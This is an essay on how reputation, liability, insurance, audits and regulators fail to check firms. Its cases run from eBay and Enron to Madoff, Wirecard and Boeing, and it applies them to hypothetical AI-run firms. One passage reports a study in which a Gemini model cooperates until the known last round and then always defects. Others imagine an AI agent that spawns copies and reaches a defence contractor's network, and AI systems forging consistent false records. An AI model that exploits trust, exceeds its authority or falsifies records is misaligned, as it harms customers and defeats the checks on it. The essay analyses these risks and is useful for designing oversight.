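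Online markets provide some evidence about how sellers behave when they have less to lose. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers on eBay over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

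This is what one would expect if sellers put in less effort once their reputation is damaged or they have decided to quit. But the cause could run the other way. A seller who falls ill or runs short of cash might ship late, collect complaints and then give up, without planning to cheat. According to an earlier version of the study, sellers can also build up good ratings by making purchases, so a new account's clean record may reveal little about how its owner treats buyers.

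Anonymous drug markets are a clearer example. Their operators often hold buyers' money until the goods arrive, and some close the site without warning and keep the money, which users call an exit scam. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest such markets, disappeared with bitcoin that press reports valued at about $12 million. A good reputation made that theft more profitable because people who trusted the site left more money with it, so G in the formula had grown along with π.

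### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have begun to test whether language models also cheat near the end of a game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on a set of games, including ten-round cooperation games whose instructions stated the number of rounds. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games.

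Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Gemini's pattern matches what Kreps and Wilson's reasoning would predict for a player that builds trust in order to exploit it later.

Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the final round probably combines a high rate against partners who had cooperated with a very low rate against those who had defected. Affonso tested the leading models against preset strategies, some of which always defect. Over whole games, Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% after a defection. Claude may have valued fairness for its own sake, or it may not have applied backward induction. Gemini's final-round rate of zero is easier to interpret, since Gemini must have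 defected even against partners who had cooperated throughout.

Results also changed a lot between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8% to 57%. The leading models played each match-up only once, for points rather than money, and newer models have since replaced them. The results probably still suggest that a company's record under one model may be a poor guide to its conduct after an update, since for customers an update could be like an unannounced change of owner.

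Hiding when a game will end seems to help sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing when it would stop, and cooperation stayed at about 89–95% through the last round. The models could also send each other messages, and the set-up differed from Affonso's in other ways, so the hidden ending may not explain the whole difference in cooperation.

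A model can also miscalculate how much future it has. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) records a Gemini model's reasoning in a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round. The model estimated that the game would last about four rounds and decided to cooperate, but the true average is 1.3 rounds. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, defecting would gain 2 points immediately and lose only about 0.7 points later, so a player who cared only about points and calculated correctly would have defected. If the game had lasted four rounds on average, the expected loss would have been 6 points and cooperation would have been correct.

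### Disposable firms and shared models

AI-run firms could easily be among the cases where reputation fails. An owner may be able to set one up in an afternoon, run it on rented computers and close it when complaints arrive. Such a firm would have no specialised equipment to lose, no severance to pay and perhaps no assets to cover damages. The owner could start again the next day with the same software and a new name. Customers who understood this would distrust every new AI-run firm, including the honest ones.

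On the other hand, a planning system doesn't retire, so it could in principle take into account profits decades away. How far ahead it plans depends on its instructions. If Wrenfield's directors tell it to maximize this year's profit, it will give no weight to losing every patient next January, however long they expect the company to last.

Sharing a model may give AI-run firms more to lose. Suppose one supplier's model runs many home care agencies, and customers who catch one agency cheating abandon them all. In the example with a 10% chance of closing, each agency's future profits are worth 59, and cheating at one agency gains 100. With two agencies, 118 is at stake, which is enough to deter cheating at just one of them.

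But the supplier could cheat at every agency at once. With 500 agencies, that would gain 50,000 and lose about 29,500, so cheating is profitable, as it was for a single firm. This is more likely when the agencies share a model, because one update can shorten visits everywhere on the same day. In a related result, Rasmusen (2012), *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, found that companies selling several products under one brand can extend a reputation from one product to another only if they have a monopoly on at least one of them. A supplier whose model earns monopoly profits in some other business might therefore have enough at stake to keep its home care agencies honest.

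The incentive to cheat also depends on who makes the decision. If 500 different people own the agencies, an owner who cheats keeps the whole gain and bears only a small part of the damage to the model's name. Klein and Leffler describe the same problem in industries where buyers can't tell which firm made a product. The model's supplier has far more to lose than any one owner, so it has a strong reason to cut off a cheating agency, if it can see how that agency uses the model.

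## Liability when the firm cannot pay for the harm

A disposable firm loses little when its customers leave, but a court can still order it to pay for the harm it caused, including harm to people who were never its customers. However, no firm can pay more than it has, so a firm with few assets may take little care to avoid causing harm.

### How small assets weaken caution

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how a shortage of assets affects spending on safety. Suppose a firm with assets y could cause a loss L. It spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. For society, the best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss:

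x + p(x)·L.

Now suppose the law makes the firm pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Lawyers call this strict liability. The firm still can't pay more than y, so if it cares only about its average result, it minimizes

x + p(x)·min(y, L),

where min(y, L) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets could cause $1 billion of harm, and spending $1 million a year on care would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall from $10 million to $1 million a year, a gain to society of $9 million before the cost of care. But the firm can pay at most $10 million, so its own expected payment would fall only from $100,000 to $10,000. It would be spending $1 million to save $90,000, so it skips the care. The firm would need about $111 million in assets before the care saved it as much as it cost.

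A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes may also enter a business it should stay out of. Suppose it earns $5 million a year before any accident. With proper care, the business would be worthwhile, because the care and the remaining risk would together cost $2 million a year. Without care, the expected harm is $10 million a year, so society loses an average of $5 million a year while the firm expects to keep $4.9 million.

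Many legal systems use a negligence rule for some accidents, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under this rule, spending the $1 million removes the firm's liability, so it takes care once its assets reach $100 million, a slightly lower threshold than under strict liability. Shavell proved that negligence has this advantage more generally. But a court has to know what reasonable care would have been, which for Wrenfield means deciding how long a visit to each patient should last.

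### Polluters and drillers

The US Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) created a good test of the model. The case concerned who must clean up a toxic site when the subsidiary that polluted it can't pay. Federal appeals courts in some regions had made the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Courts elsewhere held the parent liable only if there was fraud or some other abuse of the corporate form. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents gained protection only in the regions that had used them.

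Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Their data covered 6,953 parents. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their ground pollution by about 5–9% relative to the others. Output and employment hardly changed, but these plants made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to prevent pollution. The increase in pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts. Share prices of the parents with the most to gain rose about 1% around the court's hearing.

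The effect is modest, but the ruling removed only one source of liability, and another law still regulated waste at working plants. The plants also reported their own emissions, but they had little reason to hide an increase because the penalties were for false reports, not for reporting high emissions.

Texas made the opposite change with a 2001 law that required every oil producer to post a bond. Producers that go bankrupt can leave behind "orphan" wells that nobody has plugged, and these can pollute groundwater. A producer could deposit its own assets or buy a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer closes and leaves damage behind. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums based on a producer's finances and safety history.

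The rule took effect for each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to track what happened. The table gives the share of established producers that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bond rule arrives) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
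| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Many small firms closed, while the biggest firms were barely affected. Some of the small firms would probably have closed soon anyway, which may be why so few closed the next year. Firms that closed before the rule applied to them left about 0.08 orphan wells per lease, compared with about 0.025 for those that closed afterwards. Production fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms.

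Violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter, and blowouts per active drilling rig fell by about 69%. The evidence on blowouts is weaker, because Boomhower had only statewide monthly counts. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a fall of 51%.

Even with the bonds, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, put the cost of plugging and cleaning them up at $202 million.

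Part of the explanation may be that firms can transfer their wells to other firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Wells that have recently changed owners are 5 percentage points less likely to end up plugged, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, and the bonds that states require are often too small to make plugging worthwhile. The buyers may run old wells more cheaply, but a seller can also avoid cleanup costs by selling to a firm that will never pay them.

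### Forty companies and one planning system

A disposable AI-run firm starts with few assets, and its owner can take out the profits every month. An earlier version of the Texas study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), lists other ways to limit what victims can collect. A firm can contract risky work out to small companies, close before the claims arrive, or borrow on terms that require it to repay lenders before compensating victims.

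Small firms normally lose economies of scale, but small firms running copies of the same software could lose much less. Suppose Wrenfield has $10 million in assets and divides itself into 40 local companies, each with $250,000 and the same planning system. Five patients, each at a different company, win $2 million each in court. The undivided firm could have paid them in full, but the five companies can pay only $1.25 million in total, while the other 35 carry on as before.

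Courts sometimes hold a parent company liable despite such arrangements. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent is not liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution just because it appoints the subsidiary's directors and approves its budget, but it can be liable if it runs the polluting facility itself. If Wrenfield's parent company used its own software to schedule every visit, it would look more like an operator than a distant owner. But the court in *Bestfoods* was interpreting a pollution law, and courts might not apply the same reasoning to home care.

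Victims may also struggle to work out whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The main systems report that they stayed within their instructions, and the small agents no longer exist. A copy with an unfamiliar build number approved the connection, and nobody admits to running it.

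### Requiring money or insurance

One remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, which keeps out those with too little money. If the firm in the earlier example had to hold $111 million, it would either take care or stay out of the business. But Shavell pointed out that a minimum also excludes firms that could pay for the average harm, though not the worst case. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage but average only $100,000. A $2 million minimum would keep out an owner who was willing and able to pay the $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), he proved that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm.

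Compulsory insurance can let some of these smaller firms into the market. They seldom buy enough coverage voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses they would never bear. If someone with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

In the billion-dollar example, a fair premium for full cover is $10 million a year without care and $1 million with it. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, the firm will spend $1 million on care to save $9 million in premiums, which is also best for society. If the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the firm has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance because it no longer risks even its own $10 million. Shavell found that a minimum-asset rule can work better in such cases.

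Much depends on what insurers can observe. An insurer can check whether a factory has installed a safety valve, but to judge Wrenfield it would need to know how long visits last, how many patients fall and what changed in the last software update. Wrenfield's own systems produce most of those records. An insurer with direct access to the logs might learn more about the software's behavior than it could about a human manager's habits. Even then, an update could change the risk the day after the insurer set the premium.

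Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, prepared optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI, for use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion of claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. If the law required cover that nobody sold, it would in effect ban AI-run firms. Without such a law, an exclusion might make a rich firm more careful, because the firm would have to pay for its own accidents, but an exclusion for a $10 million firm would mostly leave victims unpaid.

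Shavell also argued that these requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are customers of the firm who understand the danger, because they already pay less for a risky product. That exception would hardly apply to Wrenfield, whose patients can't tell how risky a short visit is.

### Making owners and developers pay

A court could instead hold a wealthier party liable. In Shavell's analysis, this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has money at stake and can control what the firm does. A parent company often meets both conditions, unlike a pensioner with ten shares in Wrenfield, who meets neither.

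The developer of the planning software has money but only partial control. It could build in limits, or cut off an agency whose patients keep falling. If it can't tell careful agencies from careless ones, it will have to charge them all the same higher price, and the careful ones will subsidize the others. A developer that has released an open model can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

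Criminal penalties can deter people who have few assets, but software can't be imprisoned. Wrenfield's three directors can be, although they might truthfully say they never knew about the shorter visits. A law that punished them for failing to find out would give them a reason to read more than a quarterly summary.

Some possible accidents would cause more harm than even the richest developer could pay for. For these, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed punitive damages, which courts add to compensation. When a smaller, related accident happened and the company could still pay, the court would also charge it for the larger disaster it had risked.

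Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $2 million, because it can't lose more than $20 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a small accident. A court could close the $98 million annual gap by adding $980 million in punitive damages to each small accident. This developer could afford that, but a firm worth $10 million could not. Punitive damages, like ordinary damages, are therefore limited by what the firm can pay, unless someone with more money covers its liability. In a talk at the Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposed combining punitive damages with compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities.

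Calculating these damages requires a probability for a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large risk as it was. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that this could happen and answered that the damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. That is the right quantity, but a court would find it very hard to estimate.

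### A company designed for AI managers

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. An act on its behalf has legal effect only if it carries a digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Anyone harmed by a certified act could trace it to the A-corp and its human owner.

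The proposal is also meant to make penalties deter the AI systems themselves. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. The AI systems managing it would therefore have a reason to avoid lawsuits and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to waste their resources and fail, leaving those with consistent goals and good internal controls. They think too few owners would adopt the arrangement voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

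The certificate would help most with tracing. In the story of the home network, it could show which company authorized the connection, if the agents were required to use one. But an A-corp with $5,000 can lose no more than that, and an owner could create hundreds of them. The proposal therefore seems to need a minimum-asset or insurance rule. It also assumes that the managers try to preserve the company's future resources. A system whose only goal is to finish this month's task might accept a ruinous judgment next year. Damages would influence an A-corp more if it accumulated a fortune, but its owner might then find it harder to control.

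### Harms beyond the reach of damages

The prospect of paying damages can prevent harm that money can't repair. For example, it may persuade a home-care agency to lengthen its visits, even though no payment can undo the hip injury an 85-year-old suffers in a fall.

Damages stop deterring further harm once a company owes more than it and its insurers can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people or two million. Damages also would not deter a disaster that left no courts to award them.

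Punitive damages can't help if a disaster comes without smaller accidents first. Weil acknowledged this limit in a post for LawAI, and added that liability can't sensibly cover the harm a company near the frontier of AI may do by pushing its rivals to hurry and take less care. Making that company pay for its rivals' accidents would be neither fair nor practical.

When a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, precautions have to be in place before an accident. Shavell noted that safety regulation can require them regardless of the firm's assets, but only if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

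## Accounting frauds that lasted for years

Investors, lenders and courts judge a company largely by its accounts, so false accounts can disable several outside checks at once. Enron, Bernard Madoff's investment firm and Wirecard each issued false figures for years, and the professionals responsible for checking those figures accepted them. In each case, someone else worked out much of the truth long before the collapse.

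### Enron's partnerships with itself

Enron, a Houston gas pipeline company that had turned to energy trading, reported revenue of about $100 billion for 2000 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It used mark-to-market accounting, which let it book the estimated value of a long-term contract as profit years before the cash arrived. Because cash lagged behind profit, Enron had to borrow, and too much visible debt would have made it lose the credit rating its trading partners required.

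Enron moved debts into special purpose entities, separate legal bodies created for a single job. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled it and supplied at least 3% of its capital. An entity with $100 million of assets needed only $3 million of outside money, and the other $97 million could be debt that never appeared in Enron's accounts. Chewco, an entity set up in 1997, failed even this test because Enron had secretly put up $6.6 million of collateral behind the supposed outside money.

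Other entities, called Raptors, hid losses. Enron owned stakes in risky companies, and the Raptors promised to compensate it if those stakes lost value. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own shares, so Enron was insuring itself. Their outside investor was a partnership that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran with the board's permission. It put $30 million into the first Raptor and took out $41 million before the Raptor insured anything, so it no longer had any money at risk. When the stakes and Enron's shares fell together, the Raptors couldn't pay. An inquiry for Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, concluded that these deals had inflated profits by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

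Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest audit firms, approved Enron's accounts every year. Enron paid it about $52 million for 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, including advice on some of these entities. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that fees from it might reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from work on Enron's accounting questions.

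Many share analysts worked for banks that wanted Enron's business, and 10 of the 15 who followed the company still recommended buying its shares on November 8, 2001, the day it admitted overstating its profits since 1997. The main credit rating agencies kept Enron's debt at investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, had not fully reviewed any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997.

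The short seller Jim Chanos read Enron's public filings in late 2000, after seeing a newspaper article about energy traders' profits. He calculated that Enron earned about 7% on its capital, probably less than its cost of capital. He noticed that executives were selling their shares, and he couldn't understand the notes on Enron's deals with a partnership run by a senior officer. He bet against the company and mentioned his doubts to Bethany McLean of *Fortune*, who asked in print in March 2001 whether Enron was overpriced. That August an Enron vice-president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, of accounting scandals to come. Enron asked its usual law firm to look into her warning, on the understanding that the lawyers would not second-guess the accounting. It also took legal advice on whether it could fire her.

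Chanos made a large profit, and McLean and Watkins became well known. Fastow went to prison for six years. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive, was sentenced to 24 years, later cut to 14. Lay died before he could be sentenced. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already lost its clients. Economists have since used its collapse as a natural experiment.

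### Madoff's imaginary trades

Madoff owned a respected New York stockbroking firm. On another floor he ran a Ponzi scheme, an investment business that made hardly any investments and paid existing investors with money from new ones. He told clients that he bought 30 to 35 large American stocks, sold options that gave away part of any gain, and bought options that limited any loss. According to the ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*, investigators found that the firm had made none of its claimed trades in perhaps 13 of the scheme's 20 or so years. By December 2008 clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of it invented profit. Clients had put in, and lost, around $20 billion.

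Harry Markopolos managed options at a competing firm in Boston, which asked him to copy Madoff's strategy so that it could win some of the same clients. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, Markopolos (2009) explained why he couldn't, which he had worked out in less than four hours. Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the American stock market had fallen in 28 of them. A portfolio like his should have had a 30–60% correlation with the market, but the reported figure was 6%. There also weren't enough of the relevant options in existence for Madoff to be doing what he described, according to figures printed in the *Wall Street Journal*.

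Harry Markopolos at first thought that Madoff might be earning real but illegal profits by trading just ahead of his stockbroking customers. Then, on a trip to Europe in 2002, he met 14 private banks and funds that all boasted of special permission to give Madoff more money. A Ponzi scheme always needs more money, but someone trading ahead of customers would not want it, because it would lower his returns and make him easier to catch.

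Markopolos wrote to the SEC about Madoff in 2000, 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. He later told the House Committee on Financial Services that he put the fraud at $3–7 billion when he first wrote, $12–20 billion in 2001, $30 billion in 2005 and $50 billion at the end (*Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009).

The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff from 1992 onwards and conducted three examinations and two investigations, according to its inspector general's *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, the clearing house that would have held Madoff's shares, but they got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined him at the same time without knowing it until Madoff told one of them. One team drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but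 never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long. In the other examination, an official learned from the institution that supposedly handled Madoff's trades that the account had shown no activity in the period, but did nothing about it. During the last investigation Madoff expected a call to the clearing house to expose him, and the ABA Journal quotes him as thinking it was "game over", but nobody made the call.

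Markopolos's motives counted against him. In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005), an e-mail exchange between SEC staff, the examiner Peter Lamore wrote that Markopolos hoped to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud and understood Madoff's operations less well than the examiners did. Markopolos had asked about a reward, but in the same message he acknowledged that the SEC offered rewards only for insider trading cases. He was arguing that Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme, for which he would have received no reward.

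Many private firms also saw through Madoff. Kotz found that they had looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and decided not to invest. That protected their clients, but Madoff found other investors. When they hesitated, he told them that the SEC had already examined him, so the failed examinations helped the fraud grow.

Auditors did not stop Madoff's fraud. His own accountant, who ran a tiny suburban practice, later pleaded guilty to fraud. Larger firms audited the "feeder funds" that collected money for Madoff, but Markopolos noticed that Madoff claimed to have moved everything into US Treasury bills by the end of each year, which left auditors no stock or option positions to inspect. The biggest feeder fund also used three different auditors in three years.

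The financial crisis of 2008 ended the scheme. Investors who needed cash turned to Madoff's fund first, because it seemed the easiest investment to sell, and he ran out of money to pay them. He confessed that December, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. A court-appointed trustee has since recovered more than $14 billion. Markopolos, who had worked unpaid and at times feared for his life, told Congress that without the crisis the fraud could easily have reached $100 billion.

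### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a card payment processor based near Munich. In 2018 it joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, with a market value above €20 billion. It said that in countries where it lacked a licence, partner companies handled the payments and owed it a commission. Prosecutors allege that Wirecard booked billions of euros of invented revenue, mostly through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*.

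A company that invents sales has to explain why it lacks the cash that real sales would normally bring in. Wirecard said that a trustee held the cash in bank accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines, as security in case shoppers demanded refunds. By the end, these accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the assets Wirecard claimed.

EY, one of the four largest audit firms, approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. An auditor normally confirms a bank balance by writing to the bank. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not do this with the bank in Singapore, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. EY has said it was deceived by an elaborate fraud. Asked directly in June 2020, the two Philippine banks replied that Wirecard was not their client and that the papers were forgeries, and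 Wirecard was insolvent within about a week.

The *Financial Times* reporter Dan McCrum had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. His best evidence came from Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore who had investigated forged contracts there and been pushed out. McCrum and his colleague Stefania Palma reported the forgeries in early 2019. The paper then sent reporters to partners' addresses in the Philippines, where they found a retired seaman's family living at one and a bus company at another. In October 2019 it published a list of 34 customers whose payments the Dubai partner supposedly handled. Many of these customers had closed or told the paper they had never heard of the partner.

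The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded by taking action against the critics. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, the first German ban to protect a single company. It acted partly on a claim, which Wirecard's side had taken to Munich prosecutors, that journalists were demanding money to withhold bad news. In April it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, Palma and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Private detectives had earlier followed a short seller who accused Wirecard of money laundering in 2016. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, three months after the collapse.

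Other professionals took Wirecard's side. One bank analyst dismissed the newspaper's reports as fake news. In April 2019 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to arrange €900 million in new funding, and that August the credit rating agency Moody's gave Wirecard an investment-grade rating.

In Germany at the time, a private panel called FREP reviewed companies' accounts first, with their cooperation, and the financial regulator, BaFin, could step in afterwards in certain cases, according to ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case*. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found weaknesses in the system's independence from companies and government, in both bodies' monitoring of the market, and in FREP's examination procedures.

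Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020. He says the business was real and that a fellow executive, Jan Marsalek, who fled that year, stole the proceeds. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign of the business or of the theft. The verdict is due on January 14, 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026). Moechel (*Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion, and 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess in München*, 2026). BaFin's president lost his job. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, a trivial sum for a firm of its size. It also barred EY from taking on new listed companies and banks as audit clients for two years, which probably hurt more.

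### Where the checks failed

A check has to complete five steps. One of them, tracing the conduct to the organization, was easy in all three cases because each fraud was clearly one company's. The checks mostly failed at noticing the fraud, having a reason to act, and acting soon enough.

| Check | Enron | Madoff | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Reason to act: Andersen had doubts but wanted the fees | Noticing: feeder funds' auditors had no trades to inspect | Noticing: EY relied on balances that came through the trustee |
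| Analysts and rating agencies | Noticing and reason to act: they trusted the accounts, and analysts' employers wanted Enron's business | Not involved | Noticing: they trusted the audited accounts |
| Investors | Noticing: most relied on the professionals | Cost: sceptics kept away and others replaced them | Noticing: most relied on the professionals |
| Regulators | Noticing: the SEC stopped reading the annual reports closely | Noticing: the SEC never confirmed a trade | Noticing: BaFin suspected the critics |
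| Press and short sellers | Timing: *Fortune* raised its doubts only nine months before the bankruptcy | Reason to act: there were no shares to bet against, and a newspaper did not pursue the story | Cost: the shares kept recovering from bad news until 2020 |

In the Madoff and Wirecard cases, regulators and auditors repeatedly accepted information that the firm under examination had produced or passed along. The SEC took clearing-house records from Madoff, EY took bank balances from Wirecard's trustee, and BaFin gave weight to an accusation that had started with Wirecard. The people who recognized the frauds used information that the firm didn't control, such as published option volumes or a visit to a partner's supposed office. These checks often took little effort. Markopolos thought that an hour of phone calls to the contacts he had supplied would have stopped Madoff in early 2006.

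Enron fits this pattern less well. Andersen said that Enron had hidden the Chewco collateral from it, but Andersen knew a great deal about the Raptors, and Chanos found his clues in public filings. The professionals had enough information to be suspicious, but they also had good financial reasons to ignore it. Independent records would have exposed Wirecard's false bank balances, but they would not have removed Andersen's incentive to protect the $52 million a year it earned in fees from Enron.

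The checkers' errors were also correlated, because rating agencies relied on auditors and Madoff's investors relied on the SEC. An inspector who asked Wrenfield's software for its visit records would likewise be relying on information they hadn't checked. To learn how long visits last, the inspector would have to ask patients' families or compare the records with something like the hospital claims that exposed the missing falls.

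Frauds run by people also need helpers, who can expose them. Markopolos told Congress that Madoff had a lot of help, including computer staff who made sure that every client's statement added up. Watkins and Gill worked for the companies they warned about, and Braun's co-defendant Oliver Bellenhaus became the prosecution's main witness. Wrenfield has no such computer staff or local lawyer. Its AI systems could produce thousands of consistent records without anyone feeling guilty, although an aide who visits the patients might still notice that the records are wrong.

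### The optimist's case

An optimist can fairly point out that all three firms collapsed and that outsiders recognized the frauds early, mostly because they stood to gain. Chanos wanted a profit, McCrum wanted a story and Markopolos's employer wanted Madoff's clients. None of them needed a licence or a board seat to investigate. With better rewards and less hostility from regulators, people like them might have exposed the frauds years sooner. The US has since improved the rewards, and the SEC now pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, whatever the type of fraud.

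But investors who bet against a fraud early can lose a lot of money before it is exposed. Wirecard's shares rose from about €40 in early 2016 to more than €190 in September 2018. Someone who had borrowed and sold €1 million of them at €40 would have been down €3.75 million when the price reached €190, and might have had to close the position long before the company collapsed.

All three frauds also depended on money that didn't exist, which eventually exposed them. Madoff had to pay clients who wanted to leave, Enron had to satisfy its lenders, and Wirecard had to show an auditor €1.9 billion. Wrenfield's short visits save real money, so the company could go on for much longer than a Ponzi scheme without a crisis exposing it.

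These three are also frauds that came to light. A fund manager who invented profits in 2005, made the money back in a good year and retired would appear in the records as a success. The cases may also make the warnings look more obvious than they were. A congressman at the House Committee on Financial Services hearing said the SEC received tens of thousands of complaints a year. Nobody has counted how many people wrote equally confident letters accusing honest firms.

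## Regulators who relied on the manufacturer: Boeing and Volkswagen

Auditors mostly work from documents. Safety and pollution regulators can examine the product itself, which ought to be harder to fake than a bank balance. But the US aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff do most of the checking of a new airliner, and environmental regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, where the cars' software could detect the test.

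### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every US-built airliner before airlines can use it. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that the law lets the agency delegate much of this work to qualified private parties. About 1,500 employees on Boeing's payroll checked parts of the company's designs for the FAA, which called them authorized representatives.

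The FAA has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years, and regulators elsewhere do the same. The people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it, and the FAA could not hire enough of them. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 24 engineers, or one for every 62 representatives. Boeing's people were meant to handle familiar, low-risk items while the FAA kept the new or safety-critical ones. The safety record seemed to justify delegation, since only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018.

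In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

### Software that trusted one sensor

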